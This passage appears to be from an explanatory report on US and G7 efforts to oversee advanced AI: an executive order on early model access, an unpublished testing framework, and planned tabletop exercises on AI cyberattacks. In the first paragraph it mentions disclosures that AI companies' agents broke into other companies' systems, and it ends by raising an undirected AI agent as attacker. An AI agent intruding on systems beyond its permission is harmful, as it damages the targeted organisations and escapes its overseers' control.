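Early access to models comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. Gold (2026), in *White House to meet with top AI companies*, reports that the companies worked closely with the White House on the order and the framework that followed. In early August, officials summoned them to discuss it, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. The order predates those disclosures, so they can't have prompted it, but they may have hurried the talks. The administration has also gone beyond a voluntary framework by taking steps to prevent or delay the release of some advanced models.

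At the time of the meeting, nobody had said which part of the government would lead the reviews. The national cyber director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary were all involved, and people at the AI companies told Gold that the White House had not named anyone to deal with them. The Crimson Contagion exercise, which took the government eight months of work, had already found that players were unsure who was in charge.

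Outsiders can't tell whether an exercise shaped the framework, because they can't read it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised the framework in August and has not published it. The June order also allows many of its standards to be classified. Even the organisers of a tabletop exercise might never find out if officials used what they learned from it in the framework.

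The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, has made the clearest commitment to use the results of an exercise. In mid-October 2026 its finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok and approved tabletop exercises on cyberattacks that use the most advanced AI. According to The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks*, a Japanese finance ministry official said that the results would be used to test existing procedures and revise manuals. Private banks may join, depending on the simulation.

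Someone is already responsible for updating a manual, so anyone with access can compare the editions and see whether the exercise changed anything. Finance ministries and central banks also run the systems the exercise will cover, whereas RAND's players recommended measures that others would have to carry out. The G7 has practice with such exercises, since its cyber experts completed a simulation of a large attack across member countries on 18 May.

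Officials have announced no date for the G7's planned tabletop exercises on AI risks, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). They also haven't said whether the attacker will be a criminal using AI, whom the police could arrest, or an AI agent that nobody is directing.
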